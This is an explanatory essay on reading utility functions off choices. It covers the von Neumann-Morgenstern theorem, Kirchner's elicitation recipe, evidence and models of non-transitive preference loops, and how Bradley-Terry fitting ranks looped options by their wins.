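# Inferring utility functions from locally non-transitive preferences, and whether utilities add across combined options

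## What is a utility function, and how would one be read off a person's choices?

A utility function assigns a number to each of an agent's options, with higher numbers for options the agent prefers. Economists and decision theorists use utility functions to describe people, firms and computer programs, because a short list of numbers can replace a long list of choices. This works only if the choices are consistent. Suppose a person chooses vanilla ice cream over chocolate, chocolate over mint, and mint over vanilla. No utility function matches these choices, because vanilla's number would have to be higher than itself.

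Anyone inferring a person's utility function from their choices has to decide how to handle such cases. A separate difficulty is that there are too many possible outcomes to ask about them all. Asking about simple outcomes and adding up the answers works only if utilities can be added, which is far from obvious. Both difficulties came up in a 2022 post by Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who was interested in aligning advanced AI with human values. The post tried to turn a theorem from the 1940s into a working procedure for finding a utility function.

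### Preferences and the numbers that represent them

A preference relation records which of any two options an agent would choose. It is complete if, for every pair, the agent either prefers one option or is indifferent. It is transitive if an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A loop, or cycle, is a chain of preferences that returns to its starting option, as the ice cream choices do.

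The pseudonymous writer niplav, who has studied how to repair inconsistent preferences, represents the record as a diagram in which each option is a dot and an arrow runs from the preferred option to the other one. Two arrows in opposite directions mean the agent is indifferent, while no arrow means the entry is missing, so being indifferent between two options is distinct from being unable to compare them. With no ties or missing entries, three flavours allow eight diagrams, of which six are rankings and two are loops, one in each direction. Under the same conditions, ten options allow about 35 trillion diagrams, and only roughly one in ten million is a ranking.

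Whether completeness is a fair demand depends on what a preference is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) points out that if preferences are simply choices, completeness follows automatically, because a person who must choose will choose something. If preferences are judgements about which option is better, there can be gaps. For instance, some people probably have no view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to reach the age of sixty. Fishburn, in an expository paper on utility theory finished in 1967, noted that some behavioural scientists accept only choices as evidence of preference and disregard what people answer when asked, though he did not adopt that view himself. The dispute matters for questionnaires because a respondent who has no view on a pair but must tick a box gives an answer that looks exactly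 like a real preference.

For a finite set of options, a preference relation can be represented by numbers, with higher numbers for preferred options, if and only if it is complete and transitive. These numbers are called ordinal utilities. They show only the order of the options, so scores of 3, 2 and 1 for three flavours mean the same as scores of 1,000, 2 and 1.

Ordinal utilities are therefore useless for weighing risks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with two gambles, each decided by a fair coin. The first yields an option with ordinal utility 2 or one with utility 4, and the second yields an option with utility 0 or one with utility 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble seems better. Raising the 5 to 10 leaves the order of the options unchanged, but the averages become 3 and 5, so the second gamble seems better.

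### Lotteries and the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

For a time this seemed fatal to the idea that people should maximise average utility. According to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the economists known as ordinalists wanted to give up the idea that utility is a numerical magnitude, and without one there is nothing to average. Frank Ramsey found a solution in 1926, when he saw that choices made under uncertainty reveal more than the order of a person's preferences. John von Neumann rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version with Oskar Morgenstern in 1944.

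One way to infer a person's utilities is to offer them lotteries, which are options that yield given outcomes with given probabilities. Suppose a person choosing a holiday prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can offer them a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with some chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam. If they are indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 0.75.

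Von Neumann and Morgenstern (VNM) showed that preferences over lotteries allow such a scale exactly when they satisfy four axioms. The first two are completeness and transitivity, applied to lotteries as well as sure outcomes. Continuity requires that whenever B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence requires that a component shared by two lotteries not affect how the agent ranks them. For example, if the agent likes B at least as much as A, then it also likes a lottery with a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of C at least as much as the same lottery with A in place of B.

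An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if it ranks lotteries by their average utility under some utility function on outcomes. In a wiki entry for AI alignment researchers, Demski describes the result as "best-average-case decision making".

The holiday example shows why the axioms suffice. Suppose a lottery gives an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam. Continuity guarantees that some mixture of Cardiff and Amsterdam is as good as Bangkok, and here it is the one with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff. Independence lets us replace Bangkok with that mixture without changing how good the lottery is. The result is a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam with a 3/8 chance of Cardiff. We can reduce every lottery in this way to some chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst, and the agent prefers whichever gives the higher chance of the best. Here that chance is 0.375, which is also the lottery's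 average utility, half of 0.75 plus half of 0.

The choice of 0 and 1 for the two ends was arbitrary. Setting Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5 puts Bangkok at 4, since 4 is three quarters of the way from 1 to 5. This multiplies every old number by 4 and adds 1, and the new numbers rank all lotteries just as the old ones did. In general, if u is a VNM utility function for an agent, so is au + b for any positive number a and any number b, and all of the agent's VNM utility functions have this form. The zero point and the unit can be chosen freely, as they are for temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Changing the scale doesn't change the ratios between gaps, so the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff on both scales.

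Switching scales can change how a sum of utilities compares with another utility. On the first scale, Amsterdam and Bangkok together come to 0.75, less than Cardiff's 1. On the second, they come to 5, the same as Cardiff. Anyone who wants to add utilities must therefore first say what counts as zero.

Utilities also cannot be compared between people. In the textbook chapter *Utilities*, Alice and Bob rank their books in the same order and accept the same lottery, so they have the same VNM utilities. Yet Alice may love her first choice while Bob finds his miserable and the alternatives even worse.

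### Kirchner's recipe

The proof of the VNM theorem constructs the utility function, so we can read it as a set of instructions. Kirchner breaks them into three steps: list all the outcomes, sort them from worst to best, and calibrate each one with a lottery between the two extremes. In his toy example, the worst outcome is stubbing a toe, with utility 0, and the best is an ice cream sandwich, with utility 1. A mushroom risotto lies somewhere between them.

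Even the list of outcomes is impossible to complete, because it would have to contain everything that could happen to anyone, including outcomes that nobody has thought of, some of which may be better than any that people have thought of. Kirchner suggested listing only a basis, a set of elementary outcomes from which all the others can be put together. He left open what such a basis would look like and used a small toy domain instead.

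Sorting 1,000 outcomes takes about 8,500 comparisons. A thousand items have 1,000! possible orders (1,000 × 999 × 998 and so on down to 1), and each answer can at best rule out half of those that remain, so getting down to one takes log₂(1,000!), or about 8,530, comparisons. That is easier for a machine than for a person, who would need almost twelve hours without a break at five seconds a question. Kirchner estimated that as few as 3,000 comparisons would be enough, and thought a person could get through them in an afternoon. The usual formula, n log n, gives his figure if the logarithm is taken to base ten. For 100,000 outcomes the number is about 1.5 million, against Kirchner's 500,000.

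Wrong answers are a bigger problem than the length of the questionnaire. A thousand outcomes form 499,500 pairs, so a sorting method that asks about 8,500 of them infers the person's preferences for more than 98% of the pairs by assuming transitivity. One wrong answer about whether the person prefers risotto to a new pair of shoes can therefore cause the method to rank risotto incorrectly against many outcomes that the person never compared it with.

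A loop is worse, because no answer is wrong. Suppose a sorting method asks the ice cream eater about vanilla and chocolate, then about chocolate and mint. It infers without asking that vanilla beats mint, and returns the order vanilla, chocolate, mint. If it had asked about chocolate and mint, then about mint and vanilla, it would have returned chocolate, mint, vanilla. The result depends on which question was left out, and the output doesn't show that there was a loop.

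Calibration then requires indifference points, and *Utilities* describes the natural way to find one. The questioner offers a choice between the middle option and an even lottery between the extremes, then raises the chance of the best outcome if the person prefers the middle option, or lowers it if they prefer the lottery, until they prefer neither. In Kirchner's example, the preference between the risotto and the lottery flips when the chance of a stubbed toe reaches 45%, and he read this as a utility of about 0.45 for the risotto. It should be 0.55, because the risotto is exactly as good as the lottery, which gives a 45% chance of an outcome worth 0 and a 55% chance of an outcome worth 1.

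If each question halves the remaining range, seven questions determine one utility to within about a percentage point. Covering the 998 outcomes between the best and worst would therefore take nearly 7,000 questions about gambles. Kirchner considered using a paid online survey but dropped the idea because he did not expect anyone to have the patience.

Patience would not be enough, because people's choices between lotteries often break the independence axiom. The best-known case is the Allais paradox, which the economist Maurice Allais presented in the early 1950s. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, and many of them also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400.

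To calibrate the $2,400, we set the utility of winning nothing at 0 and of winning $2,500 at 1, and call the utility of $2,400 x. The first preference requires x to be greater than 0.66x + 0.33, so x must be greater than 33/34, or about 0.97. The second requires 0.33 to be greater than 0.34x, so x must be less than 33/34. No value of x satisfies both conditions. The utility calibrated for such a person depends on whether the questions involve a sure thing, and Kirchner's questions always do.

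A further difficulty arises when the worst outcome on the list is death. Many people will say that no chance of death, however small, is worth accepting for $10, which violates the continuity axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 note, and so do accept a tiny chance of death for it. This defends the axiom well but gives the questioner little help in measuring utilities. On a scale that starts at death, everyday outcomes differ by minute probabilities, and few people could say whether their break-even chance is one in a million or one in ten million.

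### Two senses of "local"

Loops arise in the second step of the recipe. niplav observes that preferences over sure outcomes can violate only completeness and transitivity, because continuity and independence are about lotteries. How much a loop distorts the sorted list depends on where the loop lies, and "local" has two meanings here.

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, use both meanings. They study how to build one ranking out of many comparisons, such as film ratings by different viewers, and they note that even a single person can produce loops by judging options on several criteria. They illustrate the first meaning with a large group of gourmets, whose preferences may form one loop among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas and another among caviar, foie gras and truffles. Nearly all of the gourmets still prefer anything in the second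 group to anything in the first. Preferences are locally non-transitive in this sense when their loops stay within a small group of options and the order across groups is consistent. The order of the 4th, 60th and 100th items in such a ranking can be trusted, although the order of the 27th, 28th and 29th means little.

Jiang and colleagues call a loop of three options local, wherever those options stand in the ranking, and a longer loop global if it does not break up into loops of three. If every pair has been compared and there are no ties, any longer loop contains a loop of three. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a loop; if A beats C, then A, C and D form one. So, without ties, a longer loop can lack a loop of three only if some comparisons are missing.

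Jiang and colleagues connect the two meanings loosely. They expect the ranking to be sound on a coarse scale if nearly all the inconsistency is in loops of three. That is a reasonable reading when the data are sparse, but it needs more care when the data are complete, because all inconsistency then reduces to loops of three. These can include a loop in which the top item beats the middle one, the middle one beats the bottom one, and the bottom one beats the top. Such a loop undermines the whole ranking, even though no loop can be shorter.

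### The questions that the recipe left open

To deal with loops, Kirchner stopped sorting and fit a small neural network to the pairwise choices, which gave him a plausible scale even when some of the choices ran in a circle. Other methods produce a different ranking from the same loop, and one reader doubted that highly inconsistent preferences should be forced into a utility function at all. This leaves open whether a loop should be averaged out, broken at one link, or left as it is.

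The other question is how to get the utility of a combination of outcomes from the utilities of its parts. A basis of elementary outcomes saves work only if this can be done, and the simplest rule would be to add them. A reader objected with an example. Suppose a life with vanilla ice cream has one utility and a life with chocolate ice cream has another. By the VNM theorem, the utility of an even chance of either life is the average of the two. Does it follow that the utility of a life with both flavours is the sum of the two utilities?

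## Why do preferences loop between similar options?

Some loops come from careless answers, and others come from a rule for comparing options that produces loops even when applied carefully. The difference matters when inferring a utility function because asking the same questions again will expose careless answers, but a person who follows such a rule will give the same looping answers every time.

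### Errors

Suppose a person prefers vanilla to chocolate, chocolate to mint and vanilla to mint, but has a 10% chance of answering each question wrongly. The answers form a loop if only the vanilla-mint answer is wrong (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 8.1%) or if only that answer is right (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.9%), so loops appear 9% of the time. They appear about 1% of the time if the error rate is 1%, and 25% of the time if the answers are random. People make more errors when two options are close in value. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2023) calls this one of the most robust facts in psychology. Errors should therefore produce loops mainly among similar options.

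The number of loops is a poor guide to the number of errors. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine someone who chooses between 102 options, numbered 0 to 101, and always prefers the higher number, with one exception. If the exception is that they prefer 0 to 2, there is one three-option loop. If they prefer 0 to 101, there are 100 such loops, because each option from 1 to 100 forms a loop with 0 and 101. If they prefer 0 to 1, there are no loops, because the preferences still form a consistent ranking with 0 and 1 swapped.

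### Differences too small to notice

In *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, Peter Baumann (2022) describes a row of coffees, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste a single grain, so a person is indifferent between any cup and the next. The same person may still clearly prefer the cup with no sugar to the cup with 10,000 grains.

In 1956 the psychologist Duncan Luce introduced the term semiorder for preferences of this kind. The person prefers the more valuable of two options only if their values differ by more than some threshold, and is otherwise indifferent. With a threshold of 5 and options worth 0, 4 and 8, the person is indifferent between the first two and between the last two, but prefers 8 to 0, so indifference is not transitive. Strict preference is still transitive, because if A beats B by more than 5 and B beats C by more than 5, then A beats C by more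 than 10.

So a threshold alone never creates a loop of strict preferences, but it can create a loop of choices when the person has to pick one of the two options. If they toss a coin whenever they can't tell two options apart, then a quarter of the time they will choose 0 over 4 and 4 over 8. Together with their choice of 8 over 0, this makes a loop.

The loop becomes certain if a second consideration always breaks the ties in the same direction. Baumann adds a payment of one cent for every grain of sugar. Each cup then seems better than the one before, because it tastes the same and comes with more money. But the person may find the last cup so disgusting that they would rather have the first cup and one cent than the last cup and $100.

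### Comparing one attribute at a time

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky saw that sensible people might make many choices this way. His example is an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are imprecise. If two candidates' IQs differ by more than 3 points, the employer picks the one with the higher score, and otherwise the more experienced one. Suppose Ann has an IQ of 120 and six years of experience, Bob 123 and four years, and Carol 126 and two years. The employer picks Ann over Bob and Bob over Carol for their experience, but Carol over Ann for her IQ.

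This rule can only produce loops among similar candidates, because the employer always prefers the higher IQ when two candidates are more than 3 points apart. In a loop of three, every candidate beats one rival and loses to the other. The candidate with the lowest IQ must beat someone within 3 points, and the candidate with the highest must lose to someone within 3 points, so all three are within 6 points of each other. This makes the employer's preferences locally non-transitive, like those of the gourmets.

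Tversky generalised the rule into what he called the additive difference model. Let dᵢ be A's advantage over B on attribute i, measured on the person's own scale of value for that attribute and negative if B is better. The person chooses A over B when

f₁(d₁) + f₂(d₂) + … + fₙ(dₙ) > 0.

Each function fᵢ gives the weight of a difference on attribute i. It is continuous and increasing, and fᵢ(−d) = −fᵢ(d), so an advantage of A over B counts for A as much as it counts against B. The employer's rule is a limiting case, in which the function for IQ is flat near zero and then jumps.

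If every fᵢ is a straight line through zero, the model reduces to adding up each option's values and comparing the totals. The totals are a utility function, so there are no loops. Tversky proved how far this can be relaxed:

- With one attribute, choices are always transitive.
- With two attributes, they are transitive if and only if the two functions are the same apart from a change of unit, so that f₁(d) = f₂(td) for some positive t.
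- With three or more attributes, they are transitive if and only if every function is a straight line through zero.

With two attributes and the same function f for both, the person chooses A when f(d₁) is greater than f(−d₂). Since f is increasing, this means that d₁ + d₂ is positive, so the person chooses as if adding up values, however f curves.

A third attribute rules out this way of avoiding loops. Suppose again that the same f applies to every attribute. Let Y be better than option X by a on the first attribute and worse by a on the third, so that they tie. Let Z be better than Y by b on the second attribute and worse by b on the third, so that they tie too. Transitivity then requires X and Z to tie. Compared with X, Z is better by a on the first attribute, better by b on the second, and worse by a + b on the third, so f(a) + f(b) must equal f(a + b). Among continuous functions, only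 straight lines through zero satisfy this for all a and b.

Suppose instead that f(d) is the square of the difference, with its sign kept, and that three options score (2, 1, 0), (0, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 2) on three attributes. The first beats the second by 2 on one attribute and loses by 1 on each of the others, for a total of 4 − 1 − 1 = 2. The second beats the third by the same total, and so does the third over the first. If f were linear, all three would tie.

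A function that ignores small differences violates the equation because it ignores each of two differences just below the threshold but counts their sum in full. A person can therefore accept a series of steps that each lose a little on one attribute and gain something noticeable on another, and object only on seeing the total loss. Tversky describes a car buyer who starts with a $2,089 model and adds power steering, a radio, power brakes and so on, because each seems cheap next to the price of the car. At $2,593 the buyer realises that the extras are not worth $504 and would rather have the basic model.

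If a person ignores differences below a threshold and counts larger ones in full, loops disappear once the options are far enough apart. When every difference among three options exceeds the threshold, the person is adding up values, so no loop is possible. With the squared function, loops can occur even among very different options, since multiplying all the scores in the example by 1,000 leaves the loop intact. Only some kinds of curve therefore confine loops to similar options.

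### Regret

Regret can produce loops even when money is all that matters. David Bell, and separately Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, proposed regret theory in 1982. In this theory, a person choosing between two lotteries considers how they will feel in each possible state of the world about what they would have won with the other lottery. They choose X over Y when the probability-weighted sum of ψ(x, y) over all states is positive, where x and y are what X and Y pay in each state, and ψ is positive for elation and negative for regret.

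Bikhchandani and Segal (2021), in *Intransitivity in the Small and in the Large*, discuss three lotteries from an experiment by Loomes, Starmer and Sugden:

| Lottery | State 1 (30%) | State 2 (30%) | State 3 (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A significant number of participants chose B over A, C over B, and A over C. Regret could lead to this if, for example, payoffs of 0, 4, 8 and 18 have utilities of 0, 1, 1.7 and 3, and elation and regret grow with the square of the difference in utility. B then beats A by 0.3 × 1.7² − 0.3 × 1.3² = 0.36. C beats B by 0.4 × 1² − 0.6 × 0.7², or about 0.11, and A beats C by 0.3 × 2² − 0.7 × 1² = 0.5. Without the squaring, choices would depend only on average utility, which is 0.9 for A, 1.02 for B and 1 for C, so there would be no loop.

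This is the additive difference model with states of the world as attributes and probabilities as weights. The loop again arises because one large difference causes more regret than two smaller differences that add up to it.

Bikhchandani and Segal prove that if regret of this form produces any loop, it produces loops among lotteries as close together as we like and among lotteries as far apart as we like. They doubt that people behave this way. Experiments typically involve less than $50, and a person may ignore the difference between 4 and 8 but not between 4,000 and 8,000. They therefore propose a model that does not simply weight regrets by probability and can restrict loops to similar lotteries. They argue for it on the grounds that people think harder about large decisions, but they offer no evidence from large stakes.

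### Tversky's gambles

To find out whether real people loop, Tversky designed five gambles in which each step down the list gives a slightly better chance of a slightly smaller prize:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

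Participants saw the prizes as numbers but the chances of winning only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some of them to ignore the small differences in chance between neighbouring gambles and choose the larger prize. He expected the same people to choose e over a, because the difference in chance between those two was obvious.

He first invited 18 Harvard undergraduates to a preliminary session and kept the eight who showed roughly this pattern, choosing the larger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs and e over a. Each then chose between every pair 20 times over five weekly sessions. Tversky counted a gamble as preferred if the person chose it more than half the time. By this standard, six of the eight had loops in the predicted direction, and five of the six loops were significant in his statistical test. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over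 c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but e over a 85%.

Because of the selection, these figures do not show how common loops are. Tversky wanted to know whether he could produce them reliably. A follow-up with 36 new students supports his explanation. With the original gambles, 13 students met the selection criterion. Only six did when he doubled the size of the steps in the chance of winning, which made the steps harder to overlook.

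A second experiment tested the threshold more directly. Students chose between college applicants described by their intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. Tversky selected 15 of 36 students, estimated how large a difference in ability each one needed before acting on it, and built new sets of applicants around those thresholds. Loops appeared in 30.7% of the triples. The threshold rule predicted 30.2%, while transitive preferences with random variation predicted 19.9%.

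None of these students had noticed their loops, and some flatly denied having any. One said "I must have made a mistake somewhere" when shown the record, but found the threshold rule reasonable once Tversky explained it. The choices would also fit a milder rule, in which small differences still count, but less than in proportion to their size. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and Luckman, 2024) compares explanations of both kinds.

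### Real loops or noise?

In 1985 Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed the gamble data and found that Tversky had used the wrong statistical distribution. With the correct distribution, only one participant's loop was significant.

In 2011, Regenwetter and colleagues raised the deeper objection that even a real majority loop need not come from looped preferences. They imagine an adviser who, given two places to meet her student, always chooses the closer one. On Mondays she teaches next to the alumni centre, and her ranking is alumni centre, library, coffee shop. On Wednesdays she teaches next to the library, and her ranking is library, coffee shop, alumni centre. On Fridays she teaches next to the coffee shop, and her ranking is coffee shop, alumni centre, library. Over many weeks she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni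 centre, each two thirds of the time. Her choices form a loop although her ranking is consistent every day.

They therefore proposed a different test. If a person always chooses by some ranking, whichever one it happens to be that day, then for any three options

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1.

The adviser passes, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Someone who chooses x over y and y over z 90% of the time, but x over z only 70% of the time, fails because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which is above 1, even though they have no majority loop. Six of Tversky's eight participants broke at least one such inequality, but only one did so significantly.

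Regenwetter and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 18 students they had not selected, using updated prizes and two further sets of gambles. Only one student violated the inequalities significantly, in two of the three sets. Two significant results out of 54 is about what chance would produce. Their simulations suggest that the test would have detected about three quarters of a broad range of violations.

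Birnbaum (2011) points out in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* that the test assumes a person draws a ranking afresh for each choice. It does not account for simple mistakes. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe a person who always ranks x above y above z but errs 5% of the time on each neighbouring pair and 25% of the time on x and z. The left-hand side is then 0.95 + 0.95 − 0.75 = 1.15, so this person fails the test despite having perfectly transitive preferences.

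Alós-Ferrer and colleagues used response times to try to separate preferences from noise. People decide faster when they prefer one option more strongly. Suppose someone chooses x over y 12 times out of 20. This majority could be misleading if the person leaned slightly towards x in those 12 choices and strongly towards y in the other eight, but then the choices of y should be faster. They therefore infer a preference for x only if, within every time limit, the person chose x at least as often as y. When this holds, the person leans towards x on average, whatever the shape of the noise.

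The adviser's choices show why this helps. She chooses the library over the alumni centre only on Wednesdays, when the library is the nearest of the three places and the alumni centre is the farthest. If she decides faster when the distances differ more, the choices she makes less often will tend to be her fastest. On any day, the differences in distance around the loop add up to zero, so their averages cannot all favour the choices that make up the loop, and the method would never attribute looping preferences to her.

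Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two existing experiments with gambles. In the first, 60 people faced each of 20 pairs 48 times. In the second, 30 people faced each of 10 pairs 20 times while in a brain scanner. For an average participant, the method could determine every preference in 21% of the possible cycles in the first experiment and 54% in the second. Of these cycles, 19% in the first experiment and 14% in the second were real loops.

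These rates leave out the cycles that the method could not classify. As a share of all possible cycles, the confirmed loops come to about 4% in the first experiment and 6% to 8% in the second. Majority choices alone would have suggested 21% and 15%. The unclassified cycles could be noise or real loops, so the confirmed shares are a minimum, provided that response times reflect strength of preference. If people choose large prizes quickly because they read the prize first, the method could detect loops that don't exist.

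The most frequent loops involved chains of small changes, as Tversky's theory predicts. But people often looped in the opposite direction. They repeatedly accepted a slightly smaller prize for a slightly better chance, then gave up a much better chance for a much larger prize. Tversky's explanation, that people overlook small differences in probability, seems too narrow to account for the general pattern of small steps and one large step back.

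### Can a loop be rational?

Most theorists consider loops irrational, though Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010) note exceptions. Baumann is one of the exceptions. In his main example, Fred plans to buy a slice of pizza for $2 but then thinks of spaghetti for $4, and then of saltimbocca, a veal dish, for $6. Each is much tastier than the last, and an extra $2 hardly matters to him, so he changes his mind twice. Then he compares the saltimbocca with the pizza, decides that $4 does matter, and returns to his original plan. In Baumann's numbers, each step up gains 0.3 in taste and loses 0.001 in money. Going back to the pizza loses 0.6 in taste but gains 0.799 in money.

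Baumann argues that there is nothing wrong with caring about both taste and money, or with minding a $4 difference more than twice as much as a $2 difference. Fred's loop follows from these two attitudes. Baumann says that Fred cannot do better, so it makes no sense to say that he should. Baumann would still criticise someone who cared only about taste but whose preferences between fruits looped, because nothing would explain that loop.

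Baumann rejects the suggestion that Fred should work out how good each lunch is, price included, and then compare the results. He argues that no option has a value by itself, since to value something is to prefer it to something else. This argument isn't enough, because von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities are also comparative (their zero point and unit are arbitrary) but never form loops. Baumann needs the stronger claim, which he also makes, that people can only compare options two at a time.

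The usual reply is the money pump. If Fred has the pizza, he will pay a cent to swap it for the spaghetti, another cent to swap that for the saltimbocca, and a third to get the pizza back. He ends up with the same lunch and three cents less. Baumann responds that a rational person would see what was happening and refuse to trade. He adds that indifference between coffees exposes people to the same trick, yet far fewer philosophers call it irrational. The first response is weaker than it looks, because if Fred refuses a swap, he keeps a lunch he likes less than the one on offer.

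Baumann himself raises another difficulty, which doesn't depend on trading. Suppose someone prefers vanilla to chocolate, chocolate to mint and mint to vanilla, and a die decides which flavour they get. One ticket gives them vanilla on a 1 or 2, chocolate on a 3 or 4, and mint on a 5 or 6. Another gives them chocolate, mint and vanilla for the same rolls. Whatever the die shows, the first ticket gives them the flavour they prefer, so it seems they should choose it. But both tickets give the same one-third chance of each flavour. Baumann accepts that the principle of choosing what is better in every case would have to change.

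Tversky also doubted that loops are necessarily irrational, but for a different reason. Weighing every attribute of a job or a house is hard, and comparing one attribute at a time may be a good shortcut unless someone arranges the options to exploit it. Nearly all of his participants thought their preferences should be transitive. On his view, a person may have consistent preferences that their choices only approximate, so a researcher can hope to recover them. But if Baumann is right about Fred, there is no consistent ranking of the three lunches to recover.

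## What does a model fitted to looped comparisons recover?

Kirchner's method produces a utility function whether or not the person has one. It treats each choice as a comparison between two utilities that the person perceives with random error, and it searches for the utilities that make the recorded choices most likely. Statisticians have studied such models for about a century, so we can work out what the method returns when the choices loop. If every pair of options comes up equally often, the method ranks the options by how many others each one beats.

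### From noisy perception to scores

Suppose an outcome A has a true utility u(A), but each time a person considers it they perceive u(A) plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. They choose B over A if B seems better at that moment. The difference between two independent errors of this kind is also normally distributed, with standard deviation √2σ, so

P(B over A) = Φ((u(B) − u(A)) / (√2σ)),

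where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x. Benavoli (2024), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, derives the same formula. Kirchner wrote erf(u(B) − u(A)) instead. The error function, erf, runs from −1 to 1, so his version gives two equally good outcomes a probability of 0 when it should be one half. With the constants restored, the expression is ½ + ½ erf((u(B) − u(A)) / 2σ).

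The slip doesn't affect his results, but the missing σ matters for interpreting them. Doubling σ and all the utilities leaves every probability unchanged, so choices determine differences in utility only as multiples of the noise scale σ.

Kirchner then replaced the normal curve with the logistic function, S(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which has almost the same shape and is easier to work with. The closest match is S(1.2(u(B) − u(A))/σ), which is never off by more than about one percentage point. If we call 1.2u/σ an outcome's score, then

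P(B over A) = S(score of B − score of A).

This is the Bradley-Terry model. Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. If the scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring option has a 73% chance, which rises to 88% for a gap of 2 and 95% for a gap of 3. Benavoli notes that the logistic form is exact if the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which is lopsided, instead of a normal one. According to *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022), the mathematician Ernst Zermelo introduced the model in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. The World Chess Federation uses it to rank players.

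The derivation assumes that the person makes a new error every time they consider an outcome. If they misjudged the risotto once and stuck with that value, their choices would follow a mistaken but consistent ranking and never loop. Benavoli simulated such persistent errors in a person's preferences between room temperatures. A model that assumed new errors each time fitted the mistakes as if they were real preferences, with too little uncertainty.

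To fit the scores, we need a measure of how badly they match the choices. Kirchner used the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each recorded choice, which works out as

loss = log(1 + e^(score of the rejected option − score of the chosen option)).

The loss is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.05 if the chosen option's score is higher by 3, and 3.05 if it is lower by 3. Minimising the total loss gives the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. AI companies use the same formula to train reward models, which score a chatbot's answers by how much people like them.

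### Kirchner's experiment

Kirchner tested the method on a simulated agent choosing between numbered items. He represented the items as vectors at right angles to one another and fed them to a multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network, which output one number for each item as its utility. He trained the network on pairwise choices for 250,000 steps and rescaled the utilities to run from 0 to 1.

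There were four conditions. In the first, the agent always followed a fixed ranking. In the second, it followed the ranking but reversed 10% of its choices at random. In the third, items 3 and 4 formed a loop, and in the fourth, items 3 and 7 did. Items 3 and 4 are neighbours in the ranking, so they can form a loop only if the agent sometimes chooses one and sometimes the other. Items 3 and 7 are further apart, so one reversed choice between them is enough to form a loop.

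With consistent choices, the loss was close to zero after 20,000 training steps, and the utilities rose by roughly equal amounts from item to item. With 10% of choices inverted, the network still found the right order. With loops, it found what Kirchner considered a reasonable approximation of the utility function, except that the utilities of items near the loop were squashed together.

Kirchner found the squashing exciting because he reasoned that if the agent can't reliably tell items 3 and 4 apart, their utilities might really be close. The network might then supply the spacing between outcomes as well as their order, without the thousands of questions about lotteries. The next section considers whether the gaps in such a scale measure strength of preference, but the squashing itself has a simple explanation.

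### Why the order follows the number of wins

Consider what happens to the loss when we raise one item's score slightly. For each comparison involving that item, the loss changes in proportion to the predicted chance that the item wins, minus 1 if it did win and minus 0 if it did not. At the optimum these changes must cancel out, so

predicted wins = actual wins

for every item. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, credit this result to the statistician Stephen Fienberg.

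Suppose every pair comes up equally often and A has a higher score than B. The model then gives A a better chance than B against each of the other items, and a better than even chance against B. So A has more predicted wins than B, and since each item's predicted and actual wins are equal, A also has more actual wins. By the same reasoning, two items with equal scores have equal wins. The model therefore ranks items by their number of wins, however inconsistent the choices are.

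Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this as a theorem about hidden context, their term for anything that affects people's choices but that the model does not observe. They named the rule after the Borda count, a voting method in which a candidate gets a point each time a voter ranks them above a rival. Their proof uses only the probability of each choice, so it also applies to one person whose preferences loop. The proof also covers a version of the loss that penalizes large scores.

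For Regenwetter's adviser, the hidden context is the day of the week. Over many weeks, her three meeting places win equally often, so the model gives them the same score.

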